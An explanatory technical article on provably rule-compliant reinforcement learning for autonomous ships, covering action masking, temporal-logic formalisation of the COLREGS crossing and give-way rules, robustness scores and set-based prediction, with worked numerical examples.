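# Provable rule compliance in reinforcement learning with temporal logic and action masking

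## What does provable compliance mean for a learning agent?

Provably safe reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error while a formal procedure guarantees that it meets a stated requirement, both during training and in later operation. The requirement is usually to avoid collisions, but a smaller and newer line of research uses traffic law instead. Researchers write the legal rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, and restrict the agent at every step to actions that a verification program has found compliant. In the most developed case, *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) trained an agent in simulation to steer a container ship past another vessel and proved that its actions comply with their formal version of the international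 collision regulations.

### Learning by trial and error

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent (the learning program) receives an observation of the state of the world and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and the next observation. In Krasowski and Althoff's simulator, the agent steers a ship and each step lasts ten seconds. The observation consists of 27 values, including the ship's speed and heading, the distance to its destination, and the distance and direction of any nearby vessel. An ordinary action combines one of seven accelerations with one of seven turning rates. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for a collision. It also receives smaller rewards for progress and smaller penalties for unusual speeds and detours.

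The function that maps observations to actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to explore. Standard algorithms do this by picking actions partly at random, then making those that led to higher rewards more likely.

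Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that random exploration contradicts a safety guarantee. An agent learns that collisions are bad by colliding. Its network starts with random weights, so its policy at first reflects neither the task nor the law. If the law requires a right turn and the agent picks one of its seven turning rates at random, it will hold its course or turn left four times in seven. Engineers mostly handle this by training in simulation, where collisions do no real damage. But no simulator matches the real world exactly, and the problem returns when a policy is fine-tuned on a real ship.

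### Penalties and prohibitions

The usual remedy is to put the rules into the reward. For comparison, Krasowski and Althoff trained one group of agents this way, with an extra penalty that grows as another vessel gets nearer and closes faster. In tests on new scenarios, these agents broke the formalised rules slightly less often than agents without the extra penalty, averaging 2.24 violations per voyage against 2.65. During training, both groups collided in about 5% of voyages, and that rate barely changed over three million steps.

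Penalties don't guarantee compliance, partly because other rewards can outweigh them. Suppose one policy reaches its destination in 90 voyages out of 100 and collides in 3, while another arrives in 85 and never collides. Counting only the 50 points gained for each arrival and the 50 lost for each collision, the first policy earns 4,350 points and the second 4,250, so training will favour the first. A heavier penalty would reverse this result, but the agent would still weigh it against other rewards, and it could influence the policy only through situations the agent has met.

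Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list several ways in which a reward can fail to produce safe behaviour. A designer may overlook a detail that the agent then exploits. People who teach an agent through feedback find it hard to convey constraints that seldom apply. Even a correct reward does not guarantee safe behaviour in states unlike those seen in training, and dangerous states are rare at sea. Krasowski and Althoff found only 49 critical encounters in a month of recorded traffic from three areas off the US coast.

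Better training scenarios narrow the gap. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) search for situations in which the ship under test violates the rules and then train the agent on them. They report more consistent compliance in encounters between two vessels. That may be enough for many purposes, and reward-based methods have the considerable advantage of needing no explicit model of the world. But the result covers only the situations they tested.

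With a hard restriction, a verification program determines which actions comply with the rules before the agent chooses, and an action mask gives every other action zero probability. The agent still explores at random and learns from reward, but only within the permitted set, and it cannot take a masked action however large the reward. Other methods let the agent propose any action, then replace or adjust it if it is unsafe. Methods with probabilistic guarantees fall between penalties and hard restrictions, because they bound the chance of a violation without excluding it.

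The restriction can delay the agent, as Krasowski illustrates with a vehicle that must pass a moving obstacle on the way to its goal. The vehicle grazes the obstacle under a soft penalty, but under a hard guarantee it slows down, lets the obstacle go first and arrives later.

### What the word "provable" covers

Krasowski and colleagues describe the check behind such methods as a function φ(s, a), which returns 1 if the program has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The actions that score 1 form a subset of the truly safe actions, so the check may reject a safe action that the program could not verify, but it cannot accept an unsafe one.

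In their general scheme, the guarantee for a whole voyage follows by induction. An action is permitted only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one verified action. An agent that starts in such a state therefore always has a permitted next move until the voyage ends. This argument does not depend on the neural network, so an untrained policy behind a mask complies as reliably as a trained one, although it sails less well. This is a large practical advantage over verifying the finished network, which would require covering every possible traffic situation in advance and repeating the verification after each policy update.

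A proof of compliance holds relative to a specification, a model and a list of assumptions. The specification is the formal statement that the agent's behaviour must satisfy. The proof covers only that statement, so proving that a ship never enters an occupied area does not prove that it turns to the correct side. The model describes how the ship and its surroundings can move. It can be much simpler than reality, but it must include everything the real vessels could do. If a real vessel can accelerate harder than its model allows, the proof no longer covers that vessel. The assumptions state the other conditions the proof depends on. Krasowski and Althoff, for instance, assume that there is exactly one other vessel and that the agent knows that vessel's position and velocity exactly, so their theorem does not apply to a ship with an imprecise radar.

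Compliance also differs from safety in the everyday sense. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often weaken the requirement to "legal safety", which does not count a violation against the agent if other parties made it inevitable, so a provably compliant ship can, in principle, still be in a collision.

For ships, the guarantee depends on a chain of components. The researchers first translate the legal text into formulas built from predicates, which are true-or-false tests such as "these two vessels are on a collision course". To evaluate the formulas ahead of time, the program predicts where the other vessel will go. For emergencies it uses set-based prediction, which covers the whole region the vessel could occupy instead of one likely path. A statechart, a finite machine that records which rule currently applies, determines what kind of manoeuvre the program searches for. The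 search yields a set of verified actions, and the mask removes all others. An error in one component carries through to the later ones, so if a formula misstates the law, the mask will enforce the misstatement every time.

### Two ships on the open sea

The legal text is the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGS. Governments adopted it on 20 October 1972, and it entered into force on 15 July 1977, according to the International Maritime Organization's summary of the convention. Krasowski says ships may reach safe autonomy earlier than cars because far fewer traffic rules apply on the water and vessels move slowly enough to leave time for computation.

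Two power-driven vessels, meaning vessels that machinery propels, can meet in three ways:

- **Head-on.** The vessels approach on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Each must turn to starboard, that is, to the right, so that they pass port side to port side. This is Rule 14, which the marine insurer Steamship Mutual reprints.
- **Overtaking.** One vessel comes up on another from behind and must keep clear. "Behind" means more than 22.5° abaft the beam, as the training text *Head-on Situation* explains, which is more than 112.5° away from the direction of the other vessel's bow.
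- **Crossing.** The vessels' paths intersect. Under Rule 15, which the boat owners' association BoatUS quotes, the vessel that has the other on her own starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead.

The give-way vessel must keep clear, and the stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can plan around it. In a head-on encounter, both vessels give way. BoatUS notes that the phrase "right-of-way" is rare in these rules and that it appears in the head-on rule only in the US inland version. The rules assign duties between two vessels. With three, a ship may have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another, and the COLREGS do not specify what it should do, which is why Krasowski and Althoff restrict themselves to two.

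The running example is a crossing between two vessels. The ego vessel, which the agent controls, heads north at 6 m/s, or about 12 knots. The other vessel is 2,000 m to the north and 2,000 m to the east of it, heading west at the same speed. These are their positions partway through a voyage. Each vessel is 2,000 m from the point where their paths cross, so both will arrive there after about 2,000 / 6 ≈ 333 s. These distances and speeds are within the range of Krasowski and Althoff's test encounters, which start about 2,000 to 3,500 m from the closest meeting point at speeds of 3 to 7 m/s.

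A sailor would recognise the danger from the other vessel's constant bearing, without computing anything. The other vessel starts exactly north-east of the ego vessel. After 100 s the ego vessel has moved 600 m north and the other 600 m west, so the gap has shrunk to 1,400 m in each direction, and the other vessel is still exactly north-east. Under Rule 7 in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), risk of collision exists if the compass bearing does not appreciably change. The ego vessel must give way because the other vessel is ahead and to starboard, and the other vessel must stand on because the ego vessel is to its port. Under Rule 8, a change of course should, circumstances permitting, be large enough for the other vessel to notice readily, rather than a series of small corrections.

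### From unsafe states to rules about time

Researchers have discussed risk in reinforcement learning at least since the 1990s, and demand for hard guarantees grew once deep neural networks made it realistic to use learned controllers in physical machines. Most of the provably safe methods that followed use what Krasowski and Althoff call avoid specifications, which define some states as unsafe and require that the agent never enter them. These specifications are a natural starting point because a program can check them by computing which states the system might reach and testing whether any of them are unsafe.

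Krasowski and her colleagues found the limits of this approach in 2022, when they built an agent for urban intersections that had to stay clear of the space other traffic might occupy. The checks enforcing this rule eliminated the collisions the agent would otherwise have caused, but the car waited until the intersection was certain to be free and reached its goal much less often. Krasowski attributes the drop to the specification, which ignored right-of-way rules, so the car could not count on other traffic to yield.

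Temporal logic can express such rules, and other groups had already combined it with reinforcement learning. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues used it to build a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, for problems with finitely many states and actions. In 2019 Li and colleagues handled continuous motion, but not moving obstacles outside the agent's control, so their method does not cover ordinary traffic. Krasowski and Althoff formalised the marine rules in 2021 and evaluated them on about 500 recorded encounters. They describe their 2024 method as the first to combine temporal logic rules, checked during operation, with a ship that moves continuously near a vessel it does not control.

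The crossing example shows why forbidding collisions is not enough. Suppose the ego vessel holds its course and accelerates at 0.048 m/s², the maximum available to the agent in normal operation, until it reaches its top speed of 9.5 m/s. It passes the crossing point after about 224 s, when the other vessel is still about 650 m to the east, and the two never come closer than about 550 m. A specification that forbids only collisions permits this manoeuvre, but Rule 15 prohibits it because the ego vessel was required to keep clear and crossed the other ship's bow despite having open sea to turn in. No single position along the way violates the rule, so to exclude the manoeuvre, a specification has to connect the moment the crossing situation arises with what the ego vessel does afterwards, including which way it turns and how soon.

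## How is a legal rule turned into a formula?

Three operators are enough to link the start of a crossing to the turn that should follow it. They describe a trace, which is a record of the system's states at successive time steps, ten seconds apart in Krasowski and Althoff's simulator. If φ stands for any statement that is true or false at a given step, the operators are:

- G φ, read "always φ": φ holds at this step and at every later one.
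- F φ, read "eventually φ": φ holds at this step or at some later one.
- φ₁ U φ₂, read "φ₁ until φ₂": φ₂ holds at some step, and φ₁ holds at every step before it.

An interval after an operator limits it to a time window. G[a, b] φ requires φ to hold at every step between a and b seconds from now, and F[a, b] φ requires it to hold at at least one step in that window. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". A ⇒ B means "if A then B". It is short for ¬A ∨ B, so it is true whenever A is false. A ship that never meets another vessel therefore satisfies every rule about encounters, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

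"Until" is stricter here than in ordinary English, because the formula is true only if φ₂ eventually occurs. In ordinary English, a captain who holds course "until the encounter ends" has done nothing wrong if it never ends. Under the standard definition, the rule counts as violated even if the recording stops in the middle of the encounter.

### Linear, metric and signal temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has these operators without the time windows. One can write

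G(crossing ⇒ F turn_right)

which means that whenever a crossing arises, the ego vessel turns right at that step or later. A ship that turns an hour later satisfies this. *TR2MTL* (2024), which describes a system that uses a large language model to translate road rules into logic, rejects LTL for this reason: it cannot express how long something may take.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds the windows:

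G(crossing ⇒ F[0 s, 130 s] turn_right)

Now the turn has a deadline. Krasowski and Althoff wrote their marine rules in MTL.

In signal temporal logic (STL), the basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, for example

G[0 s, 600 s](distance − 500 > 0)

which requires the vessels to stay more than 500 m apart for the next ten minutes. *TR2MTL* assigns MTL to discrete time and STL to continuous time, but practice is looser than that. Müller and colleagues use STL with discrete steps, and they point out that MTL can have a numerical reading too.

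The advantage of inequalities is that they yield a margin as well as a verdict. This margin is the robustness, written ρ. For a basic inequality it is the difference between the two sides, and for compound formulas it follows from the parts:

- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = the smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂)
- ρ(φ₁ ∨ φ₂) = the larger of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂)
- ρ(G φ) = the smallest value of ρ(φ) over the steps in question
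- ρ(F φ) = the largest value of ρ(φ) over those steps
- ρ(A ⇒ B) = the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B)

The trace satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. Müller and colleagues count zero as a violation, while Krasowski, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning*, counts it as satisfaction.

Suppose two ships are 900, 620, 540 and 700 m apart at four successive steps, and they must stay more than 500 m apart. The margins are 400, 120, 40 and 200 m. "Always more than 500 m" has a robustness of 40 m, the smallest margin, and "eventually more than 500 m" has a robustness of 400 m, the largest. If the third distance were 480 m, the robustness of "always" would drop to −20 m.

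Implications are harder to interpret. One example is the rule "if the other vessel is within 1,000 m, the ego vessel has turned by at least 20°". At a distance of 1,400 m and after a turn of 5°, the condition has a margin of 1,000 − 1,400 = −400 and the duty has a margin of 5 − 20 = −15. The rule's robustness is the larger of the negated condition margin and the duty margin, which is max(400, −15) = 400. It is high even though the ship has hardly turned, because the duty has not arisen. At 900 m, the same turn gives max(−100, −15) = −15, so the ship violates the rule.

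This calculation also compares metres with degrees, which makes no sense. Müller and colleagues instead convert every margin into seconds by dividing distances by the ship's top speed and angles by its top turning rate. For Krasowski and Althoff's container ship, with limits of 9.5 m/s and 0.03 rad/s, 400 m becomes about 42 s and 15° about 9 s. Müller and colleagues also compute the margin of the condition separately from the margin of the duty, so readers can see when the duty never arose, even if the score is high.

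Robustness is useful for finding near-violations and for training, but an action mask needs only a yes-or-no verdict, which is all Krasowski and Althoff's formulas give.

### The wording of the crossing rule

Three of the COLREGS set out the duty of a give-way vessel in a crossing. Rule 15 determines which vessel must keep clear. Rule 16, reprinted in Knowledge of Sea's *COLREG in easy language (Rule 15 & 16)* (2019), requires that vessel to "take early and substantial action", as far as possible. Rule 8 describes that action. Under the US inland version in OpenJurist's *Part B*, a change of course alone may be the most effective action if there is enough sea room and the change is substantial and made in good time. The vessels must also pass at a safe distance.

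In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), a study of German road rules, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll separate two steps in a translation like this. Codification turns the sentence into a logical skeleton with a premise and a conclusion. Concretisation then gives each predicate in the skeleton an exact meaning. For the crossing rule, the skeleton is short:

G(crossing with risk of collision ⇒ (substantial turn to the right, early ∧ risk of collision ends, in good time))

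Most of the difficulty lies in the second step. The legal text leaves "risk of collision", "substantial" and "early" to the sailor's judgement, but a program needs a number for each.

*Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2021), which their 2024 paper revises, covers only power-driven vessels in good visibility, with deep water and no fairways. Under these assumptions, it formalises all or part of nine of the convention's 38 rules. The restriction to open water also avoids some legal disputes about which rule applies. For instance, the UK Supreme Court had to consider whether the crossing rules still bind an outbound ship in a narrow channel when another ship is preparing to enter it.

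### Who is crossing whom

The predicate "crossing" is true for the ego vessel when three tests succeed together:

crossing ⟺ in_right_sector ∧ orientation_towards_left ∧ collision_possible

The sector test checks whether the other vessel's centre lies between 5° and 112.5° clockwise from the ego vessel's bow. The upper limit is the legal boundary of the overtaking sector. The lower limit is a choice, because Rule 14, in Steamship Mutual's reprint, describes head-on courses as "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal" without giving an angle. Krasowski and Althoff report that researchers usually set this limit at 5° or 10°. In the running example the other vessel is 45° to starboard, so the test succeeds.

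The orientation test requires the other vessel's course to point between 5° and 175° to the left of the ego vessel's course. This excludes a ship that is ahead to starboard but sailing away to the right. In the example, the other vessel heads west, which is 90° to the left of north.

What remains is the risk of collision. A simple program could raise an alarm whenever two ships come within a fixed distance, but Krasowski and Althoff note that this ignores their direction of travel and produces many false alarms. They use a velocity obstacle instead, a construction that Fiorini and Shiller introduced for mobile robots in 1998. It works as follows:

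1. Replace both vessels with circles.
2. Shrink the ego vessel to a point, and enlarge the other vessel's circle by the ego vessel's radius so that nothing is lost.
3. Draw the two tangents from the point to the enlarged circle. They form a cone.
4. Subtract the other vessel's velocity from the ego vessel's. If this relative velocity points into the cone and neither vessel changes course or speed, the circles will touch.

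In an equivalent test, Krasowski and Althoff shift the cone by the other vessel's velocity and check whether the ego vessel's velocity falls inside it.

The cone's half-angle is arcsin(r/d), where r is the radius of the enlarged circle and d is the distance between the vessels. In 2021 the radius for the other vessel was one ship length. The 2024 version uses three, so the test also detects vessels that would pass within two lengths of each other. If the other vessel in the example is 175 m long, like the ego vessel, r is at least 525 m and the half-angle is at least arcsin(525/2,828) ≈ 10.7°. Subtracting the two velocities gives a relative velocity of 6 m/s north and 6 m/s east, which points exactly at the other vessel, in the middle of the cone.

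A collision course matters only if the collision is near enough in time. The second part of collision_possible is therefore

relative speed ≥ distance / 420 s

The relative speed is √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 m/s, and the distance is √(2,000² + 2,000²) ≈ 2,828 m. Dividing 2,828 m by 420 s gives about 6.7 m/s, so the condition holds. All three tests pass, so the ego vessel is the give-way vessel in a crossing.

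This inequality shows how easily a translation can go wrong. The 2021 paper prints ≤ where the 2024 paper prints ≥, although the 2021 text correctly describes the condition as a time to collision shorter than the horizon. A program that followed the 2021 formula would find no risk in the running example, because 8.5 is greater than 6.7.

The 2024 version also tests a range of speeds, up to 1 m/s above and below the ego vessel's current speed. The printed condition does not make clear whether the relative velocity has to point into the cone for at least one speed in this range or for all of them. In the example, both readings give the same result, because between 5 and 7 m/s the relative velocity never points more than about 5° away from the other vessel.

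### From a situation to a duty with deadlines

A crossing that lasts only a few seconds should not oblige a container ship to turn. Krasowski and Althoff therefore require it to persist:

persistent_crossing ⟺ ¬crossing ∧ G[10 s, 60 s] crossing

This is true at the last step before a crossing begins, if the crossing then continues until 60 seconds have passed, so it starts the clock once per encounter. To evaluate it in advance, the program predicts both vessels' positions, assuming they keep their course and speed. The 60 seconds, called the reaction time, represent the time a human operator would need to decide whether the situation will persist.

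The required turn has its own predicate, maneuver_crossing. It is true once the ego vessel's heading has changed by at least 20° since the crossing began and the change is to starboard. The vessel has the reaction time plus a manoeuvre time of 70 s to achieve this, or 130 s in total. The risk of collision must end between 60 s and 60 + 2 × 70 = 200 s. With these numbers in place, the formula is

R3: G(persistent_crossing ⇒ (F[0 s, 130 s] maneuver_crossing ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] ¬collision_possible))

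In the example, the ego vessel can fulfill one duty without fulfilling the other. The ships are equally fast, so when the ego vessel turns to starboard, the relative velocity rotates by half as much. An instant turn of 20° would rotate it by 10°, leaving it just inside a cone with a half-angle of 10.7°. That turn would satisfy maneuver_crossing, but on the cautious reading of the speed range the ego vessel would still be on a collision course and would have to turn further. If it instead sped up and crossed ahead, it could leave the collision course but would violate R3 because it never turned to starboard.

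Suppose the ego vessel in the example has just settled on its northerly course, so the crossing begins now. It must then complete its turn within 130 s. If it did nothing, the vessels would be about 1,130 m apart when the 200 s ran out. If both vessels had been on these courses for longer, the crossing would have begun about 87 s earlier, when they were about 3,560 m apart.

"Eventually" requires the risk of collision to be absent at only one step in the window, so the ego vessel could turn away and then straight back. But the outer G applies the rule at every step, so if turning back creates another persistent crossing, the premise becomes true again and a new duty begins. The 2021 version had a loophole because it required only that "crossing" become false, which could happen if the other vessel moved out of the right sector while the two were still on a collision course. The 2024 version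 closes this loophole by requiring the collision course itself to end.

### The rulebook and its order

R3 is one of six rules. Each has a situation on the left of the arrow and a duty on the right, except R2, which is a plain speed limit.

| Rule | When it applies | What the ego vessel must do |
|---|---|---|
| R1, emergency | The other vessel could reach the ego vessel's path within 180 s | Carry out an emergency manoeuvre until the other vessel is behind it, moving away and at a set minimum distance |
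| R2, safe speed | Always | Keep its speed between zero and a maximum |
| R3, crossing | The other vessel is to starboard, heading left, on a collision course | Turn right by at least 20° and end the risk, within the deadlines above |
| R4, head-on | The other vessel is within 5° of the bow, on a course within 5° of the opposite one, and a collision is possible | The same as R3 |
| R5, overtaking | The ego vessel is faster, approaches from the other's stern sector on a course within 67.5° of the other's, and a collision is possible | Turn by at least 20° to either side, within the same deadlines |
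| R6, stand-on | The other vessel is crossing from port or overtaking the ego vessel | Change course by less than 10° until it is no longer the stand-on vessel |

R2 does not appear in the final rulebook because the model of the ego vessel cannot exceed the speed limit. R6 tests only the course, although the law also requires a stand-on vessel to keep its speed. The later search for actions makes up for this by not allowing a stand-on vessel to turn or accelerate.

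The emergency rule, R1, is new in 2024. In 2021, R1 instead required vessels to keep a safe distance, and Krasowski and Althoff wrote that the law described last-minute manoeuvres too vaguely to formalise. The emergency rule reflects a change in the convention. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained when the text was new that a stand-on vessel must act once the give-way vessel can no longer avoid a collision alone. It may also act earlier, as soon as the give-way vessel is clearly not acting as required. R1 covers the obligation, but R6 does not use the earlier permission, so the ego vessel holds its course until the emergency test succeeds.

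Rules can conflict, so the rulebook also ranks them by priority. Krasowski and Althoff borrow the idea of a rulebook from Censi and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019 for specifying vehicle behaviour. R1 overrides all the other rules. The give-way rules R3, R4 and R5 come next with equal rank, and R6 comes last. Once one give-way rule applies, the other two cannot apply until the risk of collision has ended, so a ship does not switch manoeuvres partway through.

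Krasowski and Althoff justify the low rank of R6 by cases in which the other vessel changes course and the ego vessel becomes the give-way vessel. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, reply that this ranking may breach Rule 13(d), under which an overtaking vessel must keep clear until it is finally past, even if the bearing between the ships changes. Suppose a faster ship comes up on the ego vessel's starboard quarter, draws level and then turns left across its bow. The crossing predicate can now become true and R3 can take over, although the faster ship must still keep clear by law. The ego vessel's turn would often be harmless in open water, but the overtaking ship is entitled to expect the ego vessel to hold its course. The objection seems right on this point, and a formula that accounted for how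 the encounter began would meet it.

### Numbers the law does not supply

Pedersen and colleagues, who work at the ship-classification company DNV, list "safe speed", "ample time", "readily apparent" and "safe distance" among the terms that the COLREGS leave open. Krasowski and Althoff replace such terms with parameters that they set from expert knowledge. The main ones are a minimum turn of 20°, a reaction time of 60 s, a manoeuvre time of 70 s (60 s in 2021) and a horizon of 420 s.

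These values determine when a duty exists. With a horizon of 420 s, the ego vessel in the example must give way from a distance of about 3,560 m. With 300 s, the duty would begin only at about 2,550 m, so the vessel would not yet have to give way at 2,828 m. Krasowski and Althoff calculate that two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots would have to react when they are about 4,500 m apart, and they concede that this may be too cautious near a coast.

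The parameters also have to be compatible with each other. If the program detects encounters too late, an emergency can begin in the middle of an ordinary give-way manoeuvre. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the values by hand to avoid this. They did not prove that the rules can always be satisfied, and leave that to future work.

Other researchers can interpret the rules differently even when they use a similar number. In a simulation by Pedersen and colleagues, a stand-on vessel may start to manoeuvre from seven minutes (420 s) before the closest approach. In Krasowski and Althoff's rules, its duty to hold course begins at roughly 420 s. Neither number appears in the COLREGS, and the formulas cannot show whether such choices match the law.

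### Road rules and later versions

The marine formulas build on earlier work on cars. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translated motorway rules, and a paper on intersections followed in 2022. Both papers use MTL. Krasowski and Althoff built their 2021 software on the motorway project's rule monitor, which first evaluates every predicate at every time step and then checks the formulas against the resulting table of true and false values. A new rule can therefore combine existing predicates, and a change in the law may require only a new parameter.

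*TR2MTL* reports that researchers had also formalised selected rules on safe distances and overtaking by hand, from the German road traffic regulations and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Some used LTL and others used first-order logic, which has no built-in operators for time. *TR2MTL* aims to automate the translation, which would save much of this labour, but someone still has to check that each formula matches the meaning of the law.

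Since 2024, work on the marine rules has mostly added degrees of compliance to the yes-or-no verdicts. Müller and colleagues restated the three give-way rules in signal temporal logic (STL). They also changed the window for the turn so that it opens only after the encounter has persisted for the required time, and they measure the turn from the vessel's heading when the window opens.

Pedersen and colleagues wrote STL versions of eight of the COLREGS, with scores between −1 and 1. Their speed rule goes further than R2 by lowering the permitted speed in poor visibility, in dense traffic and near the shore. They tested the scores on a simulated ship that met one vessel head-on while it had to stand on for another. The ship scored −1 on the stand-on rule when it only turned to starboard. When it sailed a full circle before turning, it passed every rule, but it scored only 0.01 for action to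 avoid collision, a narrow margin that a yes-or-no formula would not show.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) builds directly on R3 to R6. It merges the three give-way rules into one specification and uses robustness to derive a legal metric for each pair of vessels. It also measures how severe a collision would be, using the highest relative speed at impact.

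Another weakness is that the predicates in R3 look ahead by assuming that both ships keep their course and speed, which a real ship may not do. *Staying on Spec* (2026) addresses this with a monitor that computes reachable sets for the other vessel from data and uses them to check compliance with the COLREGS in real time under uncertainty.

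## How does the agent allow for what others might do?

The agent cannot know in advance whether the other ship will keep its course and speed, as R3 assumes it will. Set-based prediction handles this uncertainty by computing the whole region that the other ship could occupy at each moment. If the ego vessel stays outside that region, the two cannot collide, provided that the model used to compute the region is right. Althoff and Magdici explain in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that assigning probabilities to the possible courses instead would give the chance of a collision, but could not prove that a planned manoeuvre is collision-free.

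### From a ship to a region

Krasowski and Althoff model the other vessel as a point mass, which is a point with a position and a velocity that can accelerate in any direction. It has two limits:

speed ≤ 10 m/s and acceleration ≤ 0.045 m/s²

The model treats a ship as a point with no rudder or bow, so it can slide sideways, or stop and go backwards, in ways that no container ship could. The proof still holds because these impossible motions only make the region larger, and such a simple model is quick to compute with.

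The reachable set at time t contains every combination of position and velocity that the point can have after t seconds of permitted acceleration. There are infinitely many ways to accelerate, so a program can't simulate them all, but a short calculation gives the positions. Ignore the speed limit for a moment. Without any acceleration, the vessel would reach its nominal position, p₀ + v₀t. Acceleration shifts it away from there, and the largest shift comes from accelerating at the limit in one direction throughout. Smaller shifts are possible too, in every direction, so the positions fill a disc around the nominal position with radius

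r(t) = ½ × 0.045 × t²

This is 81 m after 60 s and 729 m after 180 s.

The speed limit makes the true set smaller than the disc. The other vessel in the running example heads west at 6 m/s. If it accelerates straight ahead, it reaches the 10 m/s limit after about 89 s. After 180 s it has travelled at most about 1,620 m, whereas the disc extends to 1,809 m.

A vessel could be clear of danger at 170 s and at 180 s but cause a collision in between, so the program computes a set for each time interval as well as for single instants. Between 170 and 180 s the nominal position moves 60 m, and a 729 m disc dragged along that path covers every possible position. The program then drops the velocities from the set and keeps the positions, a step called projection.

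The prediction so far treats the vessel as a point, so the program adds the hull using the Minkowski sum, which for two sets A and B is the set of all sums a + b with a from A and b from B. If A contains the possible positions of the ship's centre, and B is the hull drawn around that centre at every heading the ship could have reached, the sum is everything the hull could cover. This is the occupancy set. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) limits the change of heading to arcsin(at/v₀). For this vessel that is 27° after 60 s, and after 133 s, when it could have come to a stop, any heading is possible. At that point, the hull of a ship 175 m long adds almost 90 m to the disc on every side.

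The ego vessel doesn't need such a region because the program has its control inputs. The program simulates a single path and moves the hull along it.

### The emergency test

The predicate is_emergency compares the two predictions. It is true if the other vessel's occupancy set overlaps the ego vessel's hull at some time in the next 180 s, assuming that the ego vessel keeps its course and speed:

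is_emergency ⟺ O_other(t) ∩ O_ego(t) ≠ ∅ for some t between 0 and 180 s

Both sets are for the same moment, so it does not matter if the other vessel can reach a place that the ego vessel has already left. The assumed path is that of a stand-on vessel, which most needs to know when keeping its course and speed has become dangerous.

At the start of the running example, the ego vessel's nominal position 180 s ahead is 1,080 m to the north. The other vessel's nominal position at that time is 920 m north and 920 m east of the ego vessel's, about 1,300 m away. The disc and the two hulls together extend about 910 m, which leaves a gap of roughly 390 m. The gap is larger at every earlier time, so there is no emergency and R3 applies.

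The program repeats the test throughout the voyage. If neither vessel changed course, the predicted distance would shrink by about 8.5 m every second, and the test would succeed after roughly a minute. R3 gives the ego vessel 130 s to complete its turn, so on these numbers an emergency would begin well before the deadline.

Even a prompt turn may not prevent an emergency. If the ego vessel immediately turns 30° to starboard while the other holds its course, they would pass about 730 m apart, and under R3 the risk of collision would be over. But about 40 s after the turn, the nominal positions for 180 s ahead are only some 860 m apart, so the disc and the hulls overlap. This meets the test for an emergency although both ships are behaving correctly. A turn of about 40° would just avoid this. Krasowski and Althoff report no such case, but it follows from their formula and published values,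 and it shows how delicate their manual tuning is. Once the test is met, an emergency controller takes over and the agent has no choice of action.

### Does the region contain every real ship?

The model's reachable sets must contain everything the real ship does, a property called reachset conformance. Researchers test this by recording real movements, computing the reachable set from each recorded starting state, and checking that the recording stays inside. If a recording leaves the set, they have to widen the model's limits. Passing the test is evidence for the model but not proof, because the next ship may behave differently.

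Koschi and Althoff cite tests of this kind for road traffic, in which all 1,074 recorded vehicles and 400 recorded pedestrians stayed inside their predicted sets. Krasowski points out that such models are harder to obtain for other traffic than for one's own vehicle, because nobody knows what the others will do next.

For ships, Krasowski and Althoff require the two limits to be conformant, but they report no test of the values 0.045 m/s² and 10 m/s. The acceleration limit may be too low. A turning ship accelerates sideways by its speed times its turning rate, so at 6 m/s the limit allows a turn of only 0.0075 rad/s, or 0.43° per second. The ego vessel can turn at 0.018 rad/s in normal operation, which at 6 m/s is a sideways acceleration of 0.108 m/s², more than twice the limit.

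If the other vessel were a ship of the same type and turned from west to south at that rate, after 180 s it would be about 1,160 m from its nominal position, far outside the 729 m disc. Either the model makes the ego vessel too agile, or the prediction is too narrow for ships like it. Wider limits would fix the prediction but lead to more emergencies.

### One path for ordinary manoeuvres

The program uses the full occupancy set only to detect emergencies. When the ego vessel has to give way in an ordinary encounter, the program assumes the other vessel will keep its course and speed, and checks each possible manoeuvre against that single path. It enlarges the other vessel's hull by two ship lengths in length and width. A manoeuvre passes if the ego vessel never touches this enlarged hull and is no longer on a collision course at the end.

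Krasowski and Althoff justify this by arguing that the ordinary collision rules rest on the implicit assumption that both vessels comply. In a crossing or an overtaking, the single predicted path is therefore the one the law prescribes for the stand-on vessel. In a head-on encounter, where both vessels must turn, predicting a straight path is cautious because it makes the ego vessel turn further than it would need to if the other vessel also turned.

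There is also a practical advantage. If the ego vessel in the earlier 30° turn had to stay clear of the full set for 200 s, the longest a manoeuvre may last, the program would have to reject the turn, even though it takes the vessel safely behind a law-abiding ship. After 200 s, the disc would have a radius of 900 m, or about 1,080 m with the hulls, while the nominal positions would be only about 980 m apart.

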